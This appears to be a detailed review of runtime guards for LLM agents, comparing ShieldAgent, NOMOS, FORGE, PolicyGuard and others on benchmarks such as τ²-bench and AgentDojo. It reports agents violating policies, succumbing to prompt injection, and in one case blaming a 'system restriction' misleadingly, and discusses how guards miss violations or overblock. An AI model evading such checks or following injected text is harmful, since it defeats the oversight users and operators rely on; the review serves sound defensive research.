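| Rules the deletion breaks | W | P(act) | P(not act) | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | allow |
| One of weight 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | allow |
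| Two of weight 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.38 | block |
| One of weight 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 | block |

ShieldAgent allows the deletion if it breaks only one rule of weight 0.4, even though ShieldAgent has determined that the data is confidential and that the user lacks authorization, and its code has correctly found the rule broken. It returns the verdict "safe" with a list of violations that includes the rule. Breaking two such rules is enough to block the deletion, because the verdict changes when W passes about 0.62.

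The choice of ε matters as much as the weights. At ε = 0, the guard blocks any action that breaks a rule with positive weight, so it is as strict as one with absolute rules. When all the rules are prohibitions, the difference can't be positive, so a threshold above 0 would block even actions that break no rules. A threshold of −1 or below would never block anything. A threshold of −0.8 would let through a deletion that breaks the rule of weight 2.

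A rule that requires an action can lead the guard to allow it even when it breaks another rule. Suppose the company's policy also obliges the agent to delete a customer's data on request, and this rule has weight V. Not acting now breaks a rule too, so the difference becomes tanh((V − W)/2). If V is 1.5 and W is 2, the result is about −0.24. This is above the original threshold of −0.3, so the guard allows a deletion that it would otherwise have blocked. The company may want this when its rules conflict. But a duty created by an extraction error has the same effect, and an example in ShieldAgent's own extraction prompt mistakenly turns a permission into a duty.

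Physical rules drop out of the calculation. `is_private IMPLIES is_red_data` doesn't mention deletion, so it either holds in both worlds or fails in both, and its weight cancels. If a model has wrongly recorded that a private file is not red data, the broken rule reveals the error but doesn't change the verdict. The rule could help only if the formula treated the facts as uncertain. The published formula gives each fact a fixed value, so it is hard to see how physical rules could make the verdict more robust, as Chen and colleagues intend.

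### Learning the weights

The weights start at random values. Training then adjusts them using examples of actions labeled safe (*y* = 1) or unsafe (*y* = −1), which may come from real records or from simulation. It tries to minimize this loss, a number that measures how wrong the current weights are:

`loss = average of max(0, −y × (P(act) − P(not act)))`

A safe action adds to the sum only if its difference is below zero, and an unsafe action only if its difference is above zero. For example, a safe action with a difference of −0.2 adds 0.2 before averaging. Training therefore lowers a rule's weight when safe actions keep breaking it. This is a sensible way to deal with a badly extracted rule, since it stops the rule from blocking ordinary work without anyone having to find the mistake.

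The formula does much less to raise weights than to lower them. If all the rules are prohibitions with positive weights, the difference is never above zero, so unsafe actions never add to the loss. Setting every weight to zero would reduce the loss to zero, but the guard could then no longer tell a forbidden deletion from a permitted one. If only unsafe actions break a rule, its weight stays at its random starting value, however important the rule is. Training does raise weights that start below zero, and in circuits with duties it can also strengthen a prohibition that a duty wrongly outweighs.

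A common remedy is to require a margin, so that an unsafe action keeps adding to the loss until its difference falls below, say, −0.5. The published loss includes neither a margin nor ε, so training separates safe from unsafe actions at zero, while the guard separates them at ε. Chen and colleagues don't compare their learned weights with equal or infinite ones, so there is no direct evidence of how much the weights contribute to ShieldAgent's results.

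### Results on ShieldAgent-Bench

Chen and colleagues built their own test set, ShieldAgent-Bench, because existing benchmarks lacked recorded runs with labels and matching policies. It contains 3,110 trajectories, which are complete records of a web agent's work on a task, including its conversations and screenshots. Half are safe and half break at least one policy. The tasks come from 960 instructions for six simulated websites, including an online shop, a forum, a map service and a copy of GitLab. The GitLab copy accounts for 900 of the trajectories.

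The researchers obtained the unsafe half by attacking the agent, either tampering with its internal memory or altering the web pages it visited. Human annotators then reviewed each trajectory's label and the list of policies it violated.

The main comparison includes GuardAgent and two guards that use GPT-4o directly. One receives the whole policy in a single prompt. The other checks the rules one by one and reports a trajectory as unsafe as soon as it finds a violation. The table lists accuracy separately for the two kinds of attack, and the other columns are averages over both.

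| Guard | Accuracy, memory attacks | Accuracy, web page attacks | False positives | Broken rules found | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 73.3% | 75.8% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule by rule | 82.0% | 81.6% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% | 84.8% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 91.7% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

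ShieldAgent is the most accurate of the four and has the fewest false positives. It also identifies 90.1% of the broken rules, which helps anyone who has to correct the guarded agent or explain a refusal. If the accuracy figures weight safe and unsafe trajectories equally, as their pairing suggests, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe ones, compared with 21% for GuardAgent.

The abstract's headline figures need some unpacking. There, Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent outperforms earlier methods by 11.3% on average, with 64.7% fewer queries and 58.2% less time. All three figures are relative to the rule-by-rule guard on this one benchmark. ShieldAgent's average accuracy is 91.05% and the rule-by-rule guard's is 81.8%, a difference of 9.25 percentage points, and 9.25 is 11.3% of 81.8. (The results section gives 10.2% for the same comparison.)

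The paper calls the rule-by-rule guard the best of the alternatives, but GuardAgent's average is higher, at 83.1%. ShieldAgent beats GuardAgent's average by about 8 points, with 27% fewer queries and 46% less time. However, the query count covers only calls to commercial models such as GPT-4o, so it leaves out ShieldAgent's two small models.

The rule-by-rule guard's false positive rate of 16.6% fits the argument that strict enforcement blocks too much. But ShieldAgent also plans its checks and uses tools and specially trained models, any of which could reduce false positives without rule weights. A fairer test would run ShieldAgent with ε set to zero.

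The benchmark also favors ShieldAgent in one respect. The researchers designed the attacks to make the agent violate policies that their own process had extracted, and they gave all four guards the same policy. The results therefore measure how well each guard finds violations of a given policy. If the extraction process had missed a requirement in GitLab's handbook, the attacks would not have targeted it, so no guard would have lost points for missing it.

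ShieldAgent did best on violations of access restrictions and of the user's instructions. Its weakest category was hallucination, where the agent gives the user false information. There its accuracy was 85.5% for memory attacks and 86.7% for web page attacks, slightly below GuardAgent's 88.1% for web page attacks. Chen and colleagues explain that recognizing a false statement often requires knowledge that the policy doesn't contain.

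They also tested ShieldAgent on three existing benchmarks, after adding policies and trajectories of their own:

| Benchmark | Single prompt | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench (business web tasks) | 74.1% | 84.0% | 91.1% |
| VWA-Adv (attacks through text and images) | 90.3% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 76.9% | 78.4% | 86.9% |

The caption to the detailed AgentHarm results states that the numbers "have been slightly perturbed", by 0.1 up or down in an alternating pattern, but gives no reason. These changes move an average over AgentHarm's eleven categories by less than 0.01 points, so they don't affect the comparison. But researchers normally report the results they measured, and readers can't recover the original figures from these.

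### The live test

In another experiment, ShieldAgent checked a web agent's actions while the agent worked and gave it feedback after each check so the agent could change what it did next. The researchers measured compliance only among tasks the agent completed successfully.

| Website | No guard | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
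| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| SuiteCRM (customer records) | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |

ShieldAgent raised compliance on every site and more than doubled it on GitLab, but about half of the successful GitLab tasks still involved a violation. Given the guard's accuracy of over 90% on recorded trajectories, one might expect far fewer violations. One possible explanation is that the guard only advised the agent, which may have ignored the advice or broken another rule while trying to follow it. Another is that a long task gives the guard many chances to miss a violation, and a single miss makes the whole task non-compliant.

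The measure also leaves out failed tasks. If a guard made the agent give up on the tasks where violations were most likely, compliance among the remaining tasks would rise even if the agent's behavior didn't improve. The comparison doesn't include success rates, so this effect could account for part of the gain.

### Tests by other groups

Two different systems are named ShieldAgent, so later comparisons are easy to misread. *StepGuard* tests ShieldAgent-THU, a 2024 model that takes about 0.9 seconds per call, and finds that it lowers the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo only from 25.1% to 18.1%. Those results don't apply to the ShieldAgent that Chen and colleagues built.

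*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does discuss this ShieldAgent and compares it with the guard the paper introduces. Its accuracy and false positive figures for ShieldAgent on ST-WebAgentBench exactly match the original ones, as does the false positive rate on AgentHarm, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests. The AgentHarm comparison is also uneven, because ShieldAgent's results are for a plain language model and QuadSentinel's are for a team of agents. The evidence for ShieldAgent's accuracy therefore still comes mainly from its developers.

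*QuadSentinel* provides new measurements of running time and token use. On AgentHarm, the unguarded agent took 10,699 seconds and used 3.9 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Adding ShieldAgent increased the running time by 6,640 seconds, or 62%, and added 7.3 million tokens, nearly tripling the total. GuardAgent added twice as much time as ShieldAgent, roughly in line with what Chen and colleagues found. QuadSentinel itself added about half as much time and half as many tokens as ShieldAgent.

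Yang and colleagues also object that ShieldAgent checks only tool calls, so when several agents work together, it doesn't see one of them pass a malicious instruction to another. They consider a probability score harder to audit than a plain logical result. Their system uses an unweighted, program-like check that identifies the broken rules and the facts responsible.

The guard also needs a way to allow actions that break a rule. In one example, an agent wants to delete a temporary log file, which the guard has wrongly recorded as critical to the system. Based on that record, the deletion breaks a rule, but a language model considers the context and allows it. A cheap model makes the first decision, and a stronger one reviews every proposed block.

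When Yang and colleagues removed the second-level review, the guard caught all the unsafe cases on AgentHarm but also blocked 34.1% of the safe ones. With the review, it blocked 2.3% of the safe cases but caught only 85.2% of the unsafe ones. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that a guard needs some way to discount the violations it finds, but it also shows how many real violations a guard can miss as a result. Because ShieldAgent's weights are fixed numbers, anyone who has the weights, the threshold and the recorded facts can calculate why a broken rule didn't lead to a block, which isn't possible with a referee's judgment.

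## The case for fixed rules with no model at run time

Anyone can recalculate ShieldAgent's score once the predicates have values, but a model still helps to supply those values each time the agent acts. Some researchers want to remove the model from that step too. They accept that a model may help turn a policy into rules, because people and programs can check the rules before anyone relies on them, but they want a fixed program to decide whether each action goes ahead. Yu and colleagues, who built the NOMOS gate, object that GuardAgent and ShieldAgent "both keep a model in the enforcement loop".

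One reason for the objection is prompt injection. Planted text can mislead a guard that reads it, but not a program that only compares an account number with a list. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make this argument against GuardAgent in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. In their comparison of guards, however, they credit ShieldAgent with deterministic enforcement, which they define as guarantees that adversarial inputs cannot bypass. That seems generous, since the models that fill in ShieldAgent's predicates read whatever the target agent has read.

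Models also make plain mistakes. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 customer-service actions that their hand-written checker had judged. The two disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the transcript showed that the model got a fact wrong. For example, it ruled that four bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. The checker was wrong in three cases, and nearly all the other disagreements came from different readings of the policy.

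### How the NOMOS gate decides

NOMOS prepares its rules before the agent starts work. A model matches clauses of the policy to candidate rules, and an ordinary program repairs or rejects candidates that could not work as written. The airline policy ended up as ten rules and the retail policy as five. Each rule has five parts, as in this one from the airline set:

```
identifier: AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       forbidden
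tools:      update_reservation_flights
predicate:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight. The agent looks up the reservation, and the gate records from the result that the cabin is basic economy. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. When the agent then calls `update_reservation_flights`, the gate finds the rule for that tool, uses the reservation number to look up the recorded cabin class, and refuses the call. The agent receives an error that includes the rule and its clause, so it can explain the refusal or try something else.

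The other type of rule, a precondition, blocks a tool until its predicate becomes true. One airline precondition blocks six tools that make changes until `user_confirmed` is true. Preconditions and prohibitions differ when a fact is missing. If the agent never looks up the reservation, the gate has no cabin on record. The prohibition "block while the cabin is basic economy" then lets the call through, whereas the precondition "block until the cabin is something else" would stop it. NOMOS therefore favors preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

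The model can choose predicates only from a closed list that people have prepared, with 34 entries in total for the airline, retail and telecom desks. For each predicate, people write the code that determines whether it is true, and they record which arguments it reads and which tools can satisfy it. This rules out vague predicates such as `handles_data_responsibly`. Grounding therefore consists of running code written in advance, and evaluation and decision are formal.

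A closed list also limits what a rule can express. The airline policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights. But upgrades and flight changes use the same tool, and the rule's one predicate checks only the current cabin, so the gate refuses permitted upgrades too.

Each confirmation can be used only once. In one recorded case, a customer agreed to a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate refused because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. Yu and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that an agent that retries by itself can drift away from what the user approved. The agent could have asked the customer again, but it apologized for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human.

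### Results at the customer-service desk

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, in 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs per condition. They scored violations with a separate hand-written set of 16 airline and 11 retail rules to avoid grading the gate by its own rules.

| | Airline, no guard | Airline, gate | Retail, no guard | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
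| Calls that violated the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" may cover several announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Violations fell sharply on both desks. The retail result is easier to interpret because the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, so the gate did not reduce violations merely by stopping the agent from acting. The confirmation precondition accounted for 61% of the gate's refusals on the airline desk and 84% on the retail desk, so the gate's main effect was to make the agent ask for confirmation first. The retail gain in tasks completed without a violation therefore depends on how the confirmation clause is read. If one "yes" may cover several changes, the gain shrinks from 6.8 points to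 0.7, which is within the margin of error.

The airline agent completed more tasks with the gate. The gain was not statistically significant for a single attempt, but it was for tasks completed two, three or four times in a row. However, an agent can pass some airline tasks by changing nothing. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a different model, Llama 3.3, the guarded agent completed 117 of 250 runs while making only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. A program that refused every change would presumably have passed those runs too, scoring at least 35.6%, compared with 22.8% for Llama without a guard.

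The gate takes about three microseconds per decision and never calls a model. Yu and colleagues also built a checker in the style of PolicyGuard, which has a model read the conversation before each change. This checker made 347 model calls in 250 airline runs, and the runs took 74% longer than with the gate. Task success did not differ significantly between the two.

### FORGE and the record of causes

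Palumbo and colleagues' system, which they first called PCAS and later renamed FORGE, also decides by fixed rules, but in a richer language. They use Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. With simpler names, their version of the basic-economy rule reads:

```
deny(call) :-
    tool(call, "update_reservation_flights"),
    reservation(call, r),
    cabin(r, "basic_economy"),
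    flights_change(r).
```

`:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The NOMOS rule lacks the last condition. A passenger who keeps the same flights and pays for a better cabin doesn't meet that condition, so this rule doesn't stop the upgrade.

A Datalog rule may also refer to its own conclusions. Palumbo and colleagues use this for a policy under which a supervisor must approve a regulatory filing. One rule makes a person's direct manager a supervisor, and a second makes that manager's own supervisors count as well, however long the chain. Many languages that allow such definitions can run forever on some inputs. The version of Datalog in FORGE always reaches an answer, and the time it needs grows only polynomially with the number of facts. (This doesn't cover outside functions that a rule may call.)

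The facts come largely from a record of causes. FORGE stores every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and links each one to the events it depended on. When a model writes a message, FORGE links that message to everything in the conversation the model received, so a "cause" is anything the model could have read, whether or not it affected the message. Before each action, FORGE follows the links backward and evaluates the rules. The action goes ahead only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

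In one example, a coding agent may not publish its changes until all of them have passed a security scan. If the agent scans, edits a file and then tries to publish, the record contains a successful scan, but the edit is not among the events that led to it. FORGE blocks publication until the agent scans again.

For a single agent, a plain list of events in order would usually be enough to catch this. The graph is more useful when several agents work together. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a team of five agents that assesses drug risks, where each new session must obtain its own approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. A shared log might show an approval before the query, but from an earlier session. FORGE checks that an approval from the current session is among the query's causes. Without a guard, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials.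 With FORGE they made none, and they reached the right conclusion in all 15 trials with or without it.

The best-known FORGE result comes from six τ²-bench tasks, which three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) each tried five times. The models succeeded in 52 of 90 trials with the policy in their instructions and no guard, and in 88 of 90 with FORGE. Yet the agents using FORGE did not receive the written policy and learned about it only from refusals. Their two failures were mistakes in carrying out the task rather than policy violations.

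Palumbo and colleagues chose the six tasks to represent different kinds of violation, so a guard had a lot to correct. The gains were much smaller on the full airline and retail benchmark, with a newer Gemini and the policy in both groups' instructions. Success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came from tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while on the remaining airline tasks it stayed at 84.8%. This is roughly what one would hope for from a guard that intervenes only when necessary. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

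Palumbo and colleagues state that no violation can occur in a system with FORGE. This guarantee covers only the rules encoded in FORGE and assumes that its facts are correct and complete. For example, both τ²-bench policies require the agent to make one tool call at a time, but the Datalog rules omit this requirement. The guarded airline agents made several calls at once in 34.0% of turns with tool calls.

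FORGE also lets a rule call an outside function, such as a language model. Palumbo and colleagues needed this for a personal assistant that tells a manager when its owner is free without revealing why the owner is away. A fixed program can check who is asking, but it can't reliably recognize a medical appointment or a family dinner in free text. The rule therefore calls a model to check whether the reply gives a reason. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could get past the model and breach the owner's privacy. Yu and colleagues exclude policies about what an agent may say.

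### Checks by solvers

Other designs make the decision with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. In the design by Winston, Winston and Just (2026), according to Yu and colleagues, people translate tool-use policies into constraints with a model's help, and the solver then checks every call. This should suit clauses that combine several quantities, such as a limit on total refunds for an order.

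A guard that checks one call at a time can still stop an agent partway through a task, for example after it has canceled an old booking but before it has made the new one. *Soteria* (2026) tries to avoid this by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. A model writes the plan, which can start only if Dafny, an automatic program verifier, proves that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible way of carrying it out obeys the policy.

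### The cost in permitted work

A fixed rule blocks everything that meets its condition, including work the user wants done. Yu and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. Most of the rules check whether the user named the target of an action, such as the payee, channel or web address. The banking rules also allow payees from the account's transaction history.

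| Setting | Successful attacks, no guard | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In banking, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. It also blocked a bill payment when the user had named only the file containing the account number, because the gate can't distinguish that number from one an attacker has planted. The overall drop in completion rate from 79.2% to 70.8% could be due to chance, since there are only 16 tasks. A defense supplied with AgentDojo that restricts the agent to the tools it seems to need lowered the completion rate to 58.3% and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed.

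In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent sent money on the attacker's instructions to someone the user had paid before. The policy permits payments to known payees. The money did not reach the attacker, so AgentDojo doesn't count these runs as successful attacks, and the figure for banking remains zero.

On Slack, changing one predicate affected both security and task completion. In the first set of compiled rules, a rule meant to stop messages and invitations to unknown recipients checked an argument called `recipient`. Most of the tools it guarded have no such argument, so it never refused calls to them. With these rules, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks. An automatic check then replaced the predicate with a broader one that examines any kind of target. This stopped all 15 attacks but reduced task completion to 14.3%.

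Ordinary Slack work consists largely of acting on things the agent finds by reading. For example, an agent might have to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team, when the user named neither the link nor the channel. A rule that checks only for names cannot distinguish this request from an attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a rule blocks little legitimate work where users name their targets, as with payments or bookings, but blocks too much to be practical for open-ended messaging. Another way of recognizing legitimate targets might block less, but they did not test one.

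### The guard agents' reply

One argument for guard agents is that fixed rules take a lot of preparation. Someone has to write the predicates for each domain and describe the tools precisely enough for a program to use them. Moving from banking to the other AgentDojo settings required two more predicates, even though a model extracted the rules.

A customer-service desk makes this work fairly easy because it has a short list of tools with informative names and labeled arguments. A call to `update_reservation_flights` can mean only a few things. The web agents that ShieldAgent checks mostly click and type, and what a click does depends on the page. Nobody can prepare predicates for every page an agent might open, but developers can at least use a model to try to interpret a page that no one has seen before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the gate's facts become less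 dependable if tools return only free text.

The difference is partly one of degree, since GuardAgent also relies on a hand-written function and worked examples and was less accurate without them. Fixed rules can also cover more than calls to named tools. FORGE enforces the rule about the drug database by intercepting web requests that an agent's code makes directly. This works because someone knew the database's address and what a request to it does. A request to an unfamiliar online shop may be as hard to interpret as a click. The preparation looks manageable for a company whose agents use a few dozen internal tools, but it is hard to see how anyone could finish it for an agent that browses the open web.

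### Use in production

At least one large provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a system of this kind, which it released for general use in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write a policy in ordinary language, and the service converts it to Cedar, a language for access rules. A gateway between the agent and its tools then checks each request against the rules. AWS's documentation describes this enforcement as deterministic and independent of the agent's code. One of its examples lets an agent process refunds only below $500.

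Cedar also treats gaps in the rules differently from NOMOS. As AWS explains, Cedar denies every action unless a rule permits it, and a matching prohibition overrides any permission. If the conversion misses a permission, the agent can't do part of its job, and someone will probably notice. NOMOS allows whatever no rule forbids, so a missed clause goes unenforced and no one is alerted. AWS customers can look for mistakes before the rules take effect by running them in a mode that only logs decisions.

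The first version dealt with individual requests. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a later addition, a language called Dogwood whose rules can limit how often an agent acts and require one call to come before another.

According to the AWS documentation, a compiler that turns ordinary language into fixed rules is available for production use, but this is not evidence of how widely customers rely on it or how often the converted rules match what those customers wrote. All the evidence for NOMOS comes from benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues have published its rules but not the compiler or the gate. Palumbo and colleagues have applied FORGE to two real products, the personal assistant OpenClaw and the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor, but as research demonstrations, not services that either provider runs.

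## The case for a model that reads the whole conversation

A gate can enforce a requirement only if a program can find the facts the requirement depends on, and many requirements depend on what people said, meant or agreed to. For example, an airline's agent may book a flight only after the customer has heard the details and agreed, and may offer compensation only if the customer asks for it. Customers express agreement in many ways, and some who say "yes, but" mean no. A supervisor who wanted to know whether a customer had agreed would read the conversation, and on this view a guard should do the same.

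*PolicyGuard* supports this view with a short proof. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call, with the same arguments, in two conversations. The policy permits the call in the first, where the customer has agreed to the booking, but forbids it in the second, where the customer is still asking about prices. A guard that sees only the call must treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

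The general version measures a guard's error by the squared difference between its score (from 0 for "forbidden" to 1 for "permitted") and the truth. If *p* is the probability that a call complies, given the call and everything that came before it, the smallest average error for a guard that sees only the call is:

`average of p(1 − p) + average variance of p among histories that lead to the same call`

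The first term remains even for a guard that sees everything, and the second is the error added by ignoring the history. If customers have agreed in 80% of the cases where this booking call occurs, the best fixed score is 0.8 and the average error is 0.16. A guard that can read whether each customer agreed can reduce that error to zero, but without that information, more computation can't reduce it below 0.16.

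The proof applies only to guards that ignore the history, and the NOMOS gate and FORGE both take it into account. The argument against them has to be that programs are bad at interpreting language. According to *PolicyGuard*, FORGE's published airline rules search messages for words from hand-made lists, so they can miss a customer who agrees using words that aren't on the lists.

The PolicyGuard paper also divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them (67%) depend on more than the tool call's arguments. But by the paper's own labels, ten of the 29 need only the result of an earlier lookup, such as a reservation's cabin class, which a gate can record. The other 19 (44% of all requirements) involve the dialogue, though one of them is the limit of one tool call at a time, which a program can check by counting calls.

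### How PolicyGuard checks a call

Before the agent starts work, a model (GPT-5.4 in the main experiments) prepares a checklist for each tool:

1. It separates the tools that change records from those that only read them.
2. For each tool that changes something, it lists limits on the call and steps that the agent must complete first.
3. It collects rules that apply to several tools in a separate file for people to review.
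4. It compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them.

The checklist for booking a flight allows at most five passengers. It also requires the agent to obtain the customer's ID, search for flights, offer travel insurance, list all the booking details and get an explicit yes.

The agent's lookups go ahead unchecked. When the agent proposes a change, the software holds the call and sends one request to a second model, the verifier. The request contains the call, the full policy, the tool's checklist and the conversation so far, including tool results. The software shortens messages of more than 1,500 characters. Under its instructions, the verifier should trust tool results over customers' claims. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met and then decides whether to pass or block the call. It can pass a call with an unmet item if it concludes from the full policy that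 the item doesn't apply.

If the verifier blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences of advice for the agent. If the agent tries to book without mentioning insurance, for example, the advice might be to offer insurance at $30 per passenger, list the booking details and wait for the customer to confirm. This advice can take account of what the customer has already said, whereas NOMOS can only quote the clause the agent broke.

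A model therefore carries out all four steps of the check, none of them formally. It extracts the requirements in advance, then grounds, evaluates and decides in a single answer.

### Results on the airline desk

The main experiment used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The agent should refuse a request in 24 of them and make a change in the other 26. Each agent attempted every task four times, and a task counts in the table only if all four attempts succeeded. The verifier and the agent always used the same model. ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, is a rival system that turns the policy into Python checks.

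| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard without checklists | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

PolicyGuard improved all three agents, and the combined gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Most of the gain came from refusal tasks. Every agent passed all 24 with PolicyGuard, compared with 18, 23 and 18 without a guard. Completed change tasks rose from 13 to 15 for Claude but stayed at five for GPT-5.4 and six for Gemini. On the retail and telecom desks, which have 114 tasks each, PolicyGuard added only one completed task per desk.

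A verifier can easily score high on refusal tasks by blocking too much. When the researchers removed the dialogue from the verifier's input, leaving only tool calls and results, the agent still passed 23 of the 24 refusal tasks but failed all 104 attempts at change tasks. With the dialogue restored, it succeeded in 26% of those attempts. (This test used the version without checklists.) The researchers conclude that the dialogue is essential, but the test shows this only for their verifier, which gets the customer's confirmation only from the dialogue and has little basis for approving a change without it. A gate that records confirmations would also have that information, so the test doesn't show that a model must read the dialogue.

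GPT-5.4 passed 58% of the tasks when PolicyGuard, a separate verifier, checked its proposed changes, and 50% when it reviewed them itself with the same policy and checklist. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had already approved their request, the agent passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks with PolicyGuard and 18 without it.

Some of the verifier's mistakes came from reading the conversation too literally. In one task, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier blocked the change because the reply was not simply "yes". The agent failed this task in three of four attempts, although it had passed all four without a guard. In another task, the verifier required the agent to formally offer insurance that the customer had already declined. A keyword rule could have made the first mistake, and the main reason to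 use a model was to avoid such mistakes.

### Changing the verifier model

A verifier's quality depends on the model behind it. When the smaller GPT-5.4-mini checked GPT-5.4, the agent passed 52% of the tasks, six percentage points lower than with the full-size verifier but six higher than with no guard. The smaller verifier cut the typical delay per approved call from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds.

Yu and colleagues found a larger drop with the PolicyGuard-style checker that they compared with their NOMOS gate. With the first version of the checker, the agent passed 38.0% of the tasks five times in a row, compared with 32.0% with the gate, a difference that could be due to chance. When they switched the checker to a verifier model that ran on their own machines, the figure fell to 16.0%, significantly below the result with the gate and slightly below the 20.0% that the agent reached with no guard.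 A company that can't send customers' conversations to an outside provider might have to rely on such a model.

Runs with the first version took 37.1 seconds on average, compared with 21.3 seconds with the gate. The increase was smaller in PolicyGuard's own tests with GPT-5.4, where adding the guard raised the time per task from 32.4 to 45.3 seconds. The extra cost was only about one cent per task, so the delay probably matters more than the price.

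### Mistakes that happen before any change

PolicyGuard's result on the telecom desk is weak because an agent there can break the procedure without making a tool call that triggers the verifier. Much of the work is troubleshooting. The agent must diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check whether it helped, and the customer carries out many of the steps on their own phone. If the agent makes a mistake during this process, blocking a later tool call can't undo it.

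*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a successor that checks earlier. Before the agent starts, a model turns the policy into a graph of steps and branches. Each time the customer writes, a verifier reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step and tells the agent to do it next. Ordinary code stores the current position in the graph. With GPT-5.4, the agent passed 19.3% of telecom tasks four times in a row with no guard, 20.2% with PolicyGuard and 61.4% with PolicyGuide.

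Most of this gain seems to come from the graph. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, an agent with no guard passed 25.0%. It passed 35.0% with a verifier that had only the policy text, and 67.5% with one that had the graph, though both read the same conversations at the same moments. Even a model that reads everything benefits greatly from a procedure written out in advance. PolicyGuide can't guarantee compliance, because it stops only the first unauthorized change after each customer message. An agent that ignores its advice and immediately tries again can make the change.

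### How much of a policy needs judgment

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many requirements a program could enforce without a model. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. They found that 61% give the agent no safety policy and another 24% state only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term, so a guard has no concrete policy to enforce in 85% of them. This may reflect researchers' habits more than companies' policies, because a business that handles refunds usually has rules for them.

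Hong and colleagues then went through three policies sentence by sentence. One was the τ²-bench airline policy, and another came from CAR-bench, a test of voice assistants in cars. The third was for an assistant that handles medical records. Its benchmark, MedAgentBench, had no such policy, so they used language models to generate one. They set aside sentences that merely give information or that the agent's behavior can't fulfill. They counted a requirement as enforceable if a program could guarantee it by at least one of six methods:

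- checking a call's arguments, for example against a database
- restricting the format of the model's output
- enforcing the order of calls
- controlling where information may flow
- asking the user for confirmation through a fixed program
- replacing the model's reply with a prepared text

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
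| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

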